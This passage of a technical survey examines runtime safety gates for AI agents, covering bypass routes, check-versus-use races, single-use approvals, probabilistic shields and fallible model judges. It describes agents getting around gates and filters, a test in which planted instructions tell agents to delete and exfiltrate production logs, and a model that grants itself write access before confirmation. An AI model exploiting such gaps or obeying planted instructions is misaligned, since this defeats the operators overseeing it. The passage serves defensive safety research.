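Complete mediation fails when the agent has a second route to the same effect. If the gate checks the payment tool but a shell script can read the bank's access token, the agent can bypass the gate by paying through the script. OpenAI reported that on 20 September 2026 an agent in training got past a network filter, according to Press Trust of India (September 2026).

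The safest remedy is to remove the other route. If only the payment service holds the bank's token, a script on the assistant's server can't make a payment without going through that service.

A gate can also block an action only if the software waits for its answer. Ferrando separates *decision events*, where the software holds an operation until the gate answers, from *observation events*, which only report that something is happening. A notice that arrives just before a tool runs is still only an observation if nothing waits for the gate's reply. Ferrando's software can hold an agent's outgoing tool calls and its messages to other agents, but it can't control what a remote agent does with a task it has already received, or a call through a connection not routed through the gate.

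A call that passes through the gate can still have effects that the gate never checks. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with approval to mark an invoice as paid. A database *trigger*, a rule that runs automatically when a record changes, also inserts a notification that nobody approved. The call returns "success", so later steps proceed as if nothing unusual had happened.

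Before an operation starts, the EffectMatch system examines the program's permissions and the database's configuration, and classifies every route by which the program could make a lasting change or contact another system. EffectMatch must be able to observe or block each route, and it won't start the operation if any route is unclassified. Once these checks pass, it runs the update provisionally and compares the actual changes with the approved ones.

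Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on twelve business tasks, using 39 combinations of a task and a deliberate fault and running each three times. EffectMatch rejected all the faulty results and accepted all the clean ones. But its check for a PostgreSQL database works only in a restricted configuration, and someone must register the tables, triggers and permissions beforehand.

### What the gate has to see

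A gate can reject every violation without false blocks only if it receives enough information to recognise one. Ferrando gives an exact test. Let obs(τ) be what the gate receives from a history τ, and let b(τ) be the correct answer for that history. The observations are *sufficient* if, for any two histories τ and τ′ that can occur,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

In words, two histories that look alike to the gate must call for the same answer.

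A gate that always answers correctly exists exactly when this test succeeds. If it succeeds, all histories that look the same have the same correct answer, and the gate can give that answer. If it fails, at least two histories look the same but need different answers, and any gate will get one of them wrong because it must treat them alike. The gate can still be sound if it blocks in both cases, but one of those blocks will be false. Alglave and Cousot found the same for guards that can't tell possible worlds apart.

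Ferrando tested this on an agent that handles technical incidents and may send an external report only after someone has approved it for that incident. In seven scripted runs, the agent asked to send eight reports, six of which broke a rule. Ferrando then varied the input to the gate's approval check.

| Information about approvals | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
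| Approvals and requests, each labelled with its incident | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without the labels | 1 | 0 |
| Requests only | 0 | 2 |

Without the labels, an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B looks the same to the gate as an approval and a report for A, so the gate released the report on B. When it received no approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. These are constructed cases, so they show the mechanism but not how often it occurs.

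Filtering can also make old events look recent. Suppose a rule requires an approval within the last six events, and the gate counts only the events it receives. If an engineer filters out routine diagnostic messages, the gate counts fewer events and can accept an approval that is too old. An operator who changes the filter therefore has to repeat the test for sufficient observations, even if the rule and the gate's code stay the same.

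### Refused attempts are not effects

An unsafe call can run despite the gate if the software lets calls through when the gate fails, or if the tool starts before the gate returns its decision.

Even when the gate successfully blocks an action, recording the attempt can make it refuse later actions too. Suppose the assistant tries to pay 5,000 euros and the gate blocks it. If the gate still adds the attempt to today's total, the recorded total will be far above the cap, and the gate will refuse every other payment that day. A rule such as "the agent has never made an unapproved request" causes a similar problem. The blocked attempt stays in the history, so the rule stays broken, and a gate that blocks whenever the rule is broken will refuse everything from then on.

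Ferrando calls this *fail-stop* behaviour. An operator may want it, for instance to end a task after a suspicious request, but it isn't evidence that the later requests are unsafe.

Clearing the gate's memory after each refusal would be worse, because the memory may also record that a user has withdrawn permission. Without that record, the gate could allow a forbidden action. Ferrando instead keeps attempts in the audit record and has the gate check each new request against what has actually taken effect. In his tests, the gate refused a report that contained a secret, then allowed a harmless one without a new approval.

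If the outcome of an attempt is unknown, as with the 250-euro payment that timed out, the gate must allow for both possibilities.

### The gap between check and use

Suppose the gate confirms at 10:00 that a supplier is on the approved list. At 10:01 the finance department removes the supplier, and at 10:02 the payment goes out. The check was correct at 10:00, but the list changed before the payment service used the result. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* race, and it violates the condition that the gate must check the actual history.

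The problem is old in operating systems, where one program may replace a file after another has checked it. There is still little research on it in language-model agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, lists only two papers in this category.

Agents can act on outdated information because they take a long time to decide. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a mean delay of 6.5 seconds and a maximum of 13.2 seconds between an agent's screenshot and the resulting click across ten desktop tasks. A gate that runs its own check just before the click has a much shorter gap, but only for the facts it checks.

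#### Races between two tool calls

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) present the first study of such races in language-model agents. They took 66 tasks from a public benchmark covering banking, travel, messaging and office work, each needing at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an earlier call read something that a later call assumed to be unchanged. A badly timed change could have made those 56 tasks fail, though they did not necessarily fail.

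They tried three remedies:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor looked for risky pairs of tools, which a language model had identified from the tools' descriptions. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Fusing two tools into one operation, with no pause for the model to think in between, cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks.

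Together, the three remedies reduced the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. Fusing is the most promising, but it helps only with pairs that someone has recognised as risky, and another program can still change the state within 0.07 seconds.

#### Web pages that change

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source web-browsing agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. In one test, the user wants a ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent looks and $700 by the time it clicks.

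All ten agents failed when a price or another value changed, and when a one-time code or similar item expired. Three of them handled changes in the page's layout because they select a button by its identity instead of its position. Selecting by identity doesn't help with the ticket, because the agent still clicks the correct button after the price has changed.

Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents. While the model computes its next action, the browser records every relevant change to the page. Just before the click, the software cancels the action if the browser has recorded any change. All 14 cases could trigger the fault without the check, but none did in ten runs each with it. Telling the agent to watch for page updates had no effect.

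The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step, but left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last look at the page and the click. Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker could hardly time a change to fall within that gap, but this doesn't guarantee that none will. The check also stops the agent when a page changes for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement.

A late check can use only what it can observe. Xu tested one that compares the screen before and after the agent's decision, and it missed almost all changes that were not visible.

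The gap closes completely only if the service that performs the action also checks the condition, as part of the same indivisible step. Browsers don't currently offer this to agents. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a browser could accept a click together with a precondition, such as the expected content of the page, and perform the click only if the precondition still holds.

### What the remedies cost

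#### Locks

A *lock* prevents other programs from changing a record until the program holding the lock has finished. If the gate locks the supplier list, checks it, makes the payment and then releases the lock, nobody can remove the supplier between the check and the payment.

A lock held for a moment causes little delay, but it may not cover everything the agent relied on. *Atomix* (2026) explains that if each call has its own lock, the data can still change while the agent is planning between reading and writing, but a single lock over the whole workflow holds up unrelated work. The short lock is often enough for a gate because it protects the rules the gate enforces, such as the cap, though the agent may still buy something for a reason that no longer applies.

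Because models are slow, an agent that holds a lock while its model runs can make other agents wait a long time. *Position* (2026), which argues for more attention to concurrency in multi-agent systems, contrasts database transactions that finish in microseconds with model runs that take seconds or minutes. The usual alternative is to let all agents proceed and restart any whose data have changed, but each restart can discard minutes of work.

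Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *CoAgent*, tested both approaches on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same data, and both lost nearly all the benefit of running the agents in parallel. Their own system notifies an agent of a conflicting change, and the agent decides whether its plan needs repair. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, with correctness within 5% of that baseline. But because the system relies on the model's judgement, it can't provide the serialised decisions that a sound gate needs.

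#### Version numbers

Many services give each record a version number that changes with every edit. When the agent submits a change, it includes the version number it read, and the service refuses the change if that number is out of date. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites existing examples, including the "If-Match" condition for web requests and the "resourceVersion" field in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers.

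The service checks the record's version and acts in one step, so the record doesn't need to be locked while the agent is reasoning. A harmless edit also changes the version, so the service will block a safe action unless it can test the condition itself as part of the same operation. The version must also belong to the right record. Removing a supplier from the approved list may leave the invoice's version unchanged, in which case checking the invoice's version would miss the removal.

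#### Approvals for one state and one use

A person may approve an action minutes or hours before it runs, so the approval itself needs protection. *Loop Engineering* (2026) treats an approval as a receipt that records the approver, the action, the target and its version, the scope, and whether anyone has used the approval. For a coding agent, any change to the code invalidates the receipt, even if the merge request looks the same.

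Zhang and colleagues bind an approval to the current state, the current version of the plan and a single execution. If someone blocks a supplier after a payment to it is approved, the approval becomes void. The software marks an approval as used in one indivisible step before the action starts, so two copies of the agent can't both use it. The approval stays marked as used even if the program crashes right afterwards. This prevents a duplicate payment, but the agent may need a new approval for a payment that never happened.

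*Agenra* (2026) proves a theorem about permits of this kind. Each protected call must match an unused permit exactly, and each permit covers at most one call, even if the tool then fails. LeanGuard's confirmations are also single-use.

Single use is easy to get wrong in practice. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) examined how agent software handles approvals and found five systems in which one approval could authorise an action twice. These systems store the record of an approval's use with the state of the run, so restoring an earlier state makes the approval usable again.

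Marking each approval token as used isn't enough either, because the issuer may create a fresh token for the same action, for instance when an attacker replays the user's confirmation (*Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, 2026). The issuer therefore needs a permanent record of which actions it has authorised, and must update that record in a single step.

Strict approvals also mean more requests to the user. In the five systems in *Approve What, Exactly?* that can pause by themselves, a single model turn produced 20 pending approvals. The testers in Anthropic's study stopped few dangerous commands, so this many requests are likely to make human approval less reliable.

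### Two agents and one budget

A race can also occur when nothing outside the agents changes. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives an example in which two agents share a $100,000 budget and each sees only its own part of the state. Agent A may spend $45,000 and agent B may spend $60,000. Either purchase alone is within the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000.

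Adding a separate gate to each agent doesn't help if each gate has data on only its own agent's spending. In Ferrando's terms, each gate checks a sequence of effects that omits the other agent's purchase. Database researchers call this *write skew*. The two 150-euro payments that passed their checks at the same time had the same fault. A database with serialisable isolation can prevent it, but that remedy isn't available when the agents pay through separate outside services.

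In Sterling's solution, only a central component can change the shared state. The agents send it proposals, which it checks against the whole state. If it accepts agent A's purchase first, it refuses agent B's, since the total would exceed $100,000. Sterling proves that the declared rules hold after every change, whatever the agents propose. The proof concerns a formal model of the architecture, and he recommends extra monitoring because real software contains bugs.

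For payments through an outside service, the central component has to deduct the money when it approves a purchase. If it waits for the service to confirm, it can approve a second purchase against the same money in the meantime. Deducting at approval makes the money unavailable to other agents, even if the purchase later fails.

An operator could avoid coordination by dividing the budget in advance, with 50,000 dollars for each agent. The total can then never exceed 100,000 dollars. But the split also causes false blocks, because agent B can't make its purchase of 60,000 dollars even when agent A spends nothing.

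#### Agents that only read

An agent can cause a conflict without writing anything. Suppose one agent reads the stock records and tells another to reorder a product, while a third has just recorded a delivery. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) studies this problem under *snapshot isolation*, a common database setting in which each transaction works from a fixed copy of the data. The version tested checks for conflicts only when a transaction writes, so it doesn't check the reading agent, even though that agent's outdated conclusion affects what the other agent does. In a pilot with real language models, unchecked decisions were passed on this way in 3% of the sessions with such an agent.

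The paper recommends locking the data before the agent reads it if a failed model run would waste more work than waiting would. An operation that can't get the lock is dropped before the model runs.

### Gates that change the action

Systems often have several gates, such as separate gates for permissions, budgets and data quality. If each gate can only allow or block, combining them is simple, and the action runs only if every gate allows it. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026), another single-author preprint, confirms that the order of the gates then doesn't matter and that adding a gate never makes the system more permissive.

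This holds only while each gate can block an action on its own. Suppose instead that three gates each score an action from 0 to 1, and the action runs if the scores total at least 2. If two gates score it 1, it runs even if the third scores it 0.

Combining gates is harder when one of them corrects the action. Suppose a purchasing agent with a 60-euro limit wants to order 10 units at 5 euros each. The permission gate approves the order, which costs 50 euros. The data gate then finds that the price is out of date and corrects it to 10 euros. The order that runs costs 100 euros, an amount the permission gate never checked.

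The permission gate can also wrongly block an order. If the outdated price is 10 euros and the correct price is 5, it blocks an order that would have cost only 50 euros.

Besanson simulated purchasing decisions with public retail data and no language models. In one scenario, the limit was between the wrong order value and the corrected one. When each gate checked only the original order, 239 of the 10,164 decisions in the baseline run led to orders that exceeded the limit. Besanson designed the scenario to provoke this fault, so the figure doesn't indicate how common the fault is in real companies.

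#### Correct first, then check everything again

The repair has three steps:

1. The data gate corrects the order.
2. The software recalculates every value that depends on the correction, such as the order's total.
3. All the gates, including the data gate, check the corrected order, and it runs only if none of them rejects it.

In the example, the permission gate now receives a total of 100 euros and blocks the order. In 30 simulated runs, no order that went ahead violated any gate's rule. The procedure also never blocked an order that had clean data, permission and enough budget.

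The guarantee holds because every gate has accepted the exact order that runs. This argument depends on seven assumptions. Each gate must give the same answer for the same inputs. The number of corrections must be limited, repeating a correction must have no further effect, and the data gate must accept the replacement value. The software must recalculate all dependent values and run every gate on the final version. Nothing relevant may change between the final check and execution, or the race between check and use returns.

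Besanson marks the general theorem as "checked-scope-only". Automated reviewers confirmed it for the software he built, but not for arbitrary gates, and he notes that automated review doesn't replace human peer review.

A replacement can pass the data gate and still be wrong. In Besanson's system, replacement prices come from earlier records that the gate accepted. If an incorrect but plausible price gets through once, later corrections may copy it. In the simulation of daily orders, this happened 14.7 times per run on average. Trusting a price only after three consistent readings reduced this to 0.2, though a real price change then takes longer to reach the store of trusted prices.

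#### When two gates make corrections

The budget gate could also correct an order by reducing it to the largest quantity that fits both a cost budget and a carbon budget. Besanson compared the two possible sequences of correction on a grid of 243 combinations of quantity, prices and budgets, and the results differed in 86.

One of these cases has the same numbers as before, with 10 units, an outdated price of 5, a correct price of 10 and a cost budget of 60, plus a carbon budget of 10:

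| Sequence | After the first correction | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Price, then quantity | 10 units at 10, total 100 | 5 units at 10, total 50 |
| Quantity, then price | 10 units at 5, total 50 | 10 units at 10, total 100 |

In the first sequence, 60 euros would buy 6 units, but the carbon budget lowers the quantity to 5. In the second, the budget gate doesn't change the quantity because the order appears to cost 50 and fit both budgets. The price correction then pushes it over the cost budget. Running every gate again would catch this, so the system would remain sound, but it would block the whole order, whereas the first sequence would have bought 5 units.

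Besanson therefore always corrects the data first and argues that the written policy should specify this order. A fixed order is enough only for these two corrections. With three or more, one correction may make an earlier one necessary again, and Besanson leaves open whether the process always ends. Where blocking is safe, an operator can limit the number of rounds and block any action that still needs correcting after the last one.

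## Can risk be bounded when the environment is known only from logs?

Some useful actions carry a small risk that no analysis can remove. Suppose a clean-up service almost always deletes only temporary files, but a rare fault could make it delete production files. A sound gate that takes the fault into account must block every call to the service. An operator who needs the service can accept a limit on the risk instead. If a task consists of at most T tool calls, the requirement becomes

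Pr(the system enters U within T calls) ≤ ε

where U is the unsafe set and ε is the *risk budget*, for example 0.05. To check this, a gate needs to know how likely each outcome is, and for most software the only evidence is a log of past runs.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

The usual model is a *Markov decision process*, which gives the probability of every next state for each pair of a state and an action. From these probabilities, a computer can work out the risk of each action, meaning the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state if all later choices are as safe as possible. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, built a shield from these numbers. It allows an action a in a state s if

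c × risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, the shield permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. Because the comparison is relative, at least one action always remains, even in a state where every action is dangerous. In tests on the game Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse, learning programs with this shield caused fewer violations and needed far fewer attempts to learn.

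A shield of this kind doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) gives an example in which the shield accepts each of two actions when it checks them separately, but an agent that takes both exceeds the limit. The paper also proves that no shield can both keep every agent within a risk limit and leave alone every agent that already meets it.

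Their proof uses a small example, which translates to the office assistant as follows. A task sends the assistant to server A or server B with equal probability, and the limit on the risk of destroying a server is 50%. An assistant that would destroy A but behave well on B has a risk of 50%, which is within the limit. An assistant that would destroy whichever server it was sent to has a risk of 100%. When an assistant on server A is about to do damage, the gate can't distinguish between the two. If it allows the damage on A and, by the same reasoning, on B, the second assistant breaks the limit. If it blocks the damage on A, it interferes with the first assistant, which was within the limit. A gate for a risk limit therefore can't be both sound and transparent, unlike Ray's gate for safety properties.

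Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by requiring the agent to also declare, at each step, how it divides its remaining risk among the possible next states. In the example, the first assistant would assign all its risk to server A, so the shield could allow the damage there and forbid it on B.

### Sets of probabilities

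All of these calculations depend on the probabilities being right. Jansen and colleagues estimate them from observed frequencies. If a fault never appears in 4,000 calls, its observed frequency is zero. A shield that uses zero as the probability treats the fault as impossible, which is the same mistake as trusting a few safe test runs.

An over-approximation now has to be a set of probability distributions that contains the true one. A gate that calculates the risk under the worst distribution in the set never underestimates the true risk.

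*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. An action's probability of leading to an unsafe state is estimated from the data to be between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses 10% and allows it. Optimism can help a program that is still learning, because it can't gather data on an action it is never allowed to try, but a gate meant to guarantee the limit has to be robust.

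Statistics can provide such a set only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields built directly from the estimated probabilities with robust shields, which use these sets, in three simulated environments. The first kind often missed the required level of safety when data was scarce or moderate. The robust shields met it, but with very few samples the sets were sometimes too large to produce a shield.

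### Predicting an agent's behaviour

This work has only begun for agents built on language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, includes only one study on probabilistic safety, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as Pro2Guard.

ProbGuard describes each situation with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It uses recorded runs to learn a *Markov chain*, which gives the probability of each possible next situation. During a task, it calculates the probability that the run will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, it either stops the agent or adds a warning to the text the agent reads.

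If the system has learned from enough runs, the guarantee is that the predicted probability of staying safe is within a chosen margin of the true one, with a chosen level of confidence. It doesn't cover errors caused by leaving something important out of the chosen facts, or ensure that an agent will heed a warning. The chain also combines the agent's behaviour with the environment's, so a new model may need a new chain.

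The tested monitors lacked even this guarantee, because Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per household task, while their analysis requires between 530 and about 100,000 for a margin of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. The monitor still reduced unsafe behaviour. Without it, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Stopping the agent whenever the predicted probability of staying safe fell below 90% reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but also reduced completion to 10.4%. With warnings at the same threshold, unsafe behaviour was 14.1% and completion was 47.7%.

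### One bound for every agent

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, a preprint by Ali Baheri and Peng Wei, models the environment separately from the agent, using the logs only to learn how the environment responds to each action. The resulting bound on risk therefore applies to every agent that stays within the shield, including agents built after the operator collected the logs.

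#### The abstract state and the assumptions

An engineer chooses a short list of predicates, such as "the agent can write to production" or "the user has confirmed the change". Their values form the abstract state s, which replaces the full task transcript. The actions are types of tool call. If an argument, such as the folder to delete, affects safety, the engineer has to split that type of call into several or record the argument in the state.

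One special action, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a person. The shield lists the permitted actions for each abstract state, always including HALT. The method makes four assumptions:

1. *The Markov assumption.* Once the abstract state and the action are given, nothing else in the transcript affects the probabilities of the next abstract state.
2. *Irreversibility.* Once the system has entered an unsafe state, it counts as unsafe for the rest of the task.
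3. *A safe stop.* HALT always works and is always safe, unless harm has already happened.
4. *Independence from the agent.* The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever agent takes it.

The third assumption excludes tasks that are dangerous to leave unfinished, such as the database migration described earlier. The fourth is plausible for a file system, which deletes files the same way for everyone, but not for a person who answers differently if they suspect they are dealing with a machine.

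#### Candidate outcomes

For each state-action pair, the engineer also supplies a *candidate successor set*, K(s, a), which must contain every abstract state that could follow and may also contain others. The logs are needed only to estimate the probabilities of the states in this set.

Adding a candidate is always safe. Every distribution already in the confidence set stays there, so the set still contains the true distribution, and the calculated risk cannot go down. However, the bound becomes looser, which may cause more false blocks.

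Leaving out a real outcome breaks the guarantee, because every distribution in the set then gives that outcome a probability of zero. Suppose the engineer lists only "temporary files deleted" as an outcome of the clean-up service. That outcome gets a probability of one, so the method certifies a risk of zero however often the service deletes production files. The logs may not reveal the mistake. If the service deletes production files once in 10,000 calls on average, there is a 67% chance that 4,000 logged calls include no such deletion.

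Without further assumptions, even a very long log can't prove that an outcome is impossible, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out. They can rule out overlooked outcomes if they assume that every possible outcome has at least a certain minimum probability, but someone has to justify that minimum.

#### The confidence radius

Let p̂ be the observed frequencies of the outcomes for one state-action pair. The confidence set contains every distribution q over the candidates that satisfies

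Σ |q(s′) − p̂(s′)| ≤ β

where the sum runs over the candidate outcomes s′. The radius β is

β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2ᵏ − 2) × R / δ ) )

Here n is the number of samples, k ≥ 2 is the number of candidate outcomes, R is the number of state-action pairs, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one of the sets excludes the true distribution.

Because an agent's choices depend on what happened before, the number of samples in the logs can depend on their results. This happens, for example, if an agent abandons a tool after its first failure, and the usual formulas then no longer apply. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n for each pair before looking at the data and use only the first n samples. If a pair has fewer than n, they ignore its frequencies. The confidence set then contains every distribution over the candidates, so the calculation allows for the action causing any one of them with certainty.

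As an illustration, suppose the clean-up service has two candidate outcomes, that n is 4,000, and that there are 96 state-action pairs. With δ = 0.05,

β = √( (2/4,000) × ln(2 × 96 / 0.05) ) ≈ 0.064

Any probability added to one outcome has to come from another, and the sum counts both changes, so at most half of β, or about 0.032, can move. Even if none of the 4,000 samples shows the loss of production files, the calculation must allow for a probability of up to 3.2% per call that it happens.

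This figure is high for an event that never happened, and it falls slowly as the log grows. By the same formula, a limit of 0.1% would take about 4.1 million samples. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate each outcome separately with Clopper–Pearson intervals. Their method would give an upper limit of about 0.2% from the same 4,000 samples, but it assumes a fixed number of independent draws, which the researchers took from a simulator. The wider radius remains valid for logs in which an agent chose what to do next.

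Including extra candidates does much less harm than missing some. Increasing the number of candidates from two to ten raises the limit for an unseen outcome only from 3.2% to 4.3%.

#### Worst-case value iteration

The next step combines the risks of single calls into a bound for the whole task. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest possible risk of entering an unsafe state within k more calls, starting from s. With no calls left, it is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 everywhere else. For larger k,

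Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a, max over q in C(s, a), of Σ q(s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′)

where C(s, a) is the confidence set. The value stays at 1 in unsafe states and at 0 after a halt. The first maximum assumes that the agent makes the worst permitted choice, and the second that the environment is as dangerous as the logs allow. The second is easy to compute. Starting from the observed frequencies, the algorithm moves as much probability as the radius permits from the least dangerous outcomes to the most dangerous ones.

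In the illustration, one call to the clean-up service has a worst-case risk of 3.2%. If a successful call leaves the abstract state unchanged, the agent can call the service again. The bound is then

0.032 + 0.968 × 0.032 ≈ 0.063

for two calls and about 0.28 for ten. With a budget of 0.05 and a task of ten calls, the shield must forbid the service in that state. The engineer could instead add a predicate that records whether the agent has already used the service. The shield could then permit the first call and forbid any others, which keeps the risk at 3.2%.

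#### The theorem

Suppose the four assumptions hold and the candidate sets are complete. Baheri and Wei prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the logs, every agent that executes only permitted actions satisfies

true risk within T calls ≤ V_T(s₀)

where s₀ is the starting state. The agent may use the whole transcript, act at random or follow an attacker's instructions.

The proof is by induction on the number of calls left. With none left, the bound equals the true risk. At each earlier step, the true distribution is in the confidence set, so the worst distribution in the set gives a risk at least as high as the true one. The worst permitted action is also at least as risky as whatever the agent does. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so an operator can replace the language model without recalculating the bound.

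The probability δ applies to the bound as a whole, while ε applies to each task. If both are 0.05, the operator can be 95% confident that no task carries a risk above 5%. But if the logs happen to be misleading, the bound may be wrong for every task. Even when the bound is right, a 5% risk per task permits an average of five harmful outcomes in 100 tasks, which is far too many for a harm such as the loss of a production database.

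An algorithm then looks for a shield that meets the budget. It starts by permitting everything and removes one action from one state at a time, preferring removals that reduce the risk a lot and barely affect normal tasks. It always finds a certified shield, because the risk is zero if only HALT remains. Baheri and Wei don't claim it finds the least restrictive one. One can use the same logs to choose the shield and to certify it, since the confidence sets don't depend on which actions the shield permits.

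### Tests of the bound

The first test used a 49-cell grid with an unsafe block in the middle. An agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one, but its moves slipped 16% of the time. Because Baheri and Wei knew the true probabilities, they could compare each bound with the exact risk. They generated 100 sets of logs with 2,500 runs each and 100 sets with 12,000 runs each, and built a shield from each set. The true worst-case risk never exceeded the calculated bound or the 10% budget.

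The bounds were loose. With 12,000 runs, the average bound on risk was 7.4%, while the average true risk was 0.8%. A shield built from one such set of logs forbade 50.5% of the state-action pairs. It would have forbidden only 25.5% if the method could have used the samples it discards.

The second test used a simulated file system in which the agent had to make a change to production after receiving confirmation. It could cause harm by giving itself write access to production before the confirmation and then changing something there, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs contained 4,000 runs of a competent agent that never did either. The table compares five shields built from these logs. The results are averaged over 200 repetitions with a risk budget of 5%.

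| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary as the agent | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the estimated probabilities | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids any pair seen fewer than 10 times | none given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's robust shield | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

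The competent agent succeeded 99% of the time behind all five shields, so its success rate did not reveal that two of them were useless against an adversary. The robust shield worked because it assumed that pairs missing from the logs could cause any of their candidate outcomes, and it forbade those that could lead to harm. It learned what normal work looks like from the logs, but its information about the hazards came from the engineer's candidate sets. Its certified risk rounds to zero, which suggests that it closed off the routes to harm almost completely, much as the safe-region algorithm would have. The file-system test is therefore better evidence that the shield handles missing data well than that it can manage a small remaining risk.

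Baheri and Wei then tested the same shield, unchanged, with seven agents. One was the scripted agent, and the other six used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters at two randomness settings. In 39 of each agent's 150 runs, the first file it read contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. Without the shield, the share of unsafe runs ranged from zero to 84.7% across agents. With it, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe. At 95% confidence, the average rate of unsafe runs with the shield is at most 0.29%, but this bound applies only to these agents and this kind of attack.

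The shield's effect on useful work depended on the model. At its less random setting, the 7-billion-parameter model followed the planted instruction to a harmful outcome in 31 of the 39 attacked runs. The shield blocked only the deletions that the attacker had requested, and the success rate stayed at 55.3%. Without the shield, the 3-billion-parameter model at the same setting gave itself write access before it had confirmation. When the shield blocked this and the software prompted it for another action, the model went back to get the confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. The smallest model never succeeded at that setting, with or without the shield.

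### When the past still matters

The bound can be wrong if the hand-chosen predicates leave out something that affects the risk. Suppose the office assistant's abstract state records only whether today's payments have exceeded the cap of 1,000 euros. In the logs, payments of 400 euros break the cap 1% of the time, because the assistant rarely makes more than two a day. With the radius from the illustration, the calculated risk that three such payments break the cap is about 12%. But if an attacker gets the assistant to make three in a row, they are certain to break it. The chance that a payment breaks the cap depends on how much has already been paid that day, which the abstract state omits, so the Markov assumption is false. Adding a predicate that records whether at least 400 euros remain under the cap would fix the problem for payments of this size.

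Testing the logs can reveal some of these mistakes. Baheri and Wei tested whether the probabilities of the next state still depended on the state before the current one. They found no sign of this in any of the state-action pairs with enough data, 160 on the grid and 15 in the file system. When they removed the predicate for the user's confirmation, the test detected a dependence in four of seven pairs.

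A clean result doesn't prove the assumption, because the test can't cover actions missing from the logs and may not detect an influence from further back. Looking at more of the past requires much more data. When Baheri and Wei also took the previous action into account, no pair on the grid had enough samples left to test. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) checks recorded agent runs in a similar way, by comparing a model with one step of memory to a model with two. It applies the method only to controlled examples, not to full recordings from standard agent benchmarks.

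An operator can also allow for a limited violation of the assumption. If the rest of the transcript can change the next-state probabilities by a distance of at most η, measured like the radius, the bound on the risk increases by at most

T × η / 2

In a ten-call task, an η of only 0.01 can add 5 percentage points, the entire budget in the file-system test. The largest distance Baheri and Wei measured there was 0.08. Random variation could easily produce a value that large, but if the dependence were real, it could add up to 40 percentage points. Logs of this size therefore can't show that the assumption holds closely enough for a small risk budget.

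The theorem also assumes that the predicate values are correct. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate bounds for cases where the detectors that supply such values can fail.

All the evidence so far comes from two simple environments that Baheri and Wei built, and the language models they used are small by current standards. A more capable model would be a harder test of the candidate sets, because it might find a tool effect that the engineer didn't list. It wouldn't weaken the theorem, which already covers the worst possible agent.

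## What can be promised when a fallible model does the judging?

The guarantees so far rely on correct facts about the proposed action, and for some rules no ordinary program can supply them. Suppose the office assistant must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A program can look up the recipient, but deciding whether the email contains personal data requires understanding what it says. Deciding whether a user authorised an action in conversation requires the same kind of understanding. For such questions, developers often use a language model as a *judge*, which reads the proposed call and estimates how likely it is to break the rule.

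A gate that depends on a fallible judge is not sound, because one harmful email that the judge misreads would break the guarantee. Ray's theorem about enforceable rules doesn't apply either, since it assumes correct answers. An operator can still get probabilistic guarantees, but these depend on which actions the agent proposes.

### How misses add up

Suppose a judge misses a share β of unsafe actions, and an agent makes H unsafe attempts. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

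1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

If a judge misses 1% of unsafe actions and its misses are independent, the chance that it lets through at least one of 50 unsafe actions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. To keep that chance below 5%, the judge could miss only about one unsafe action in a thousand.

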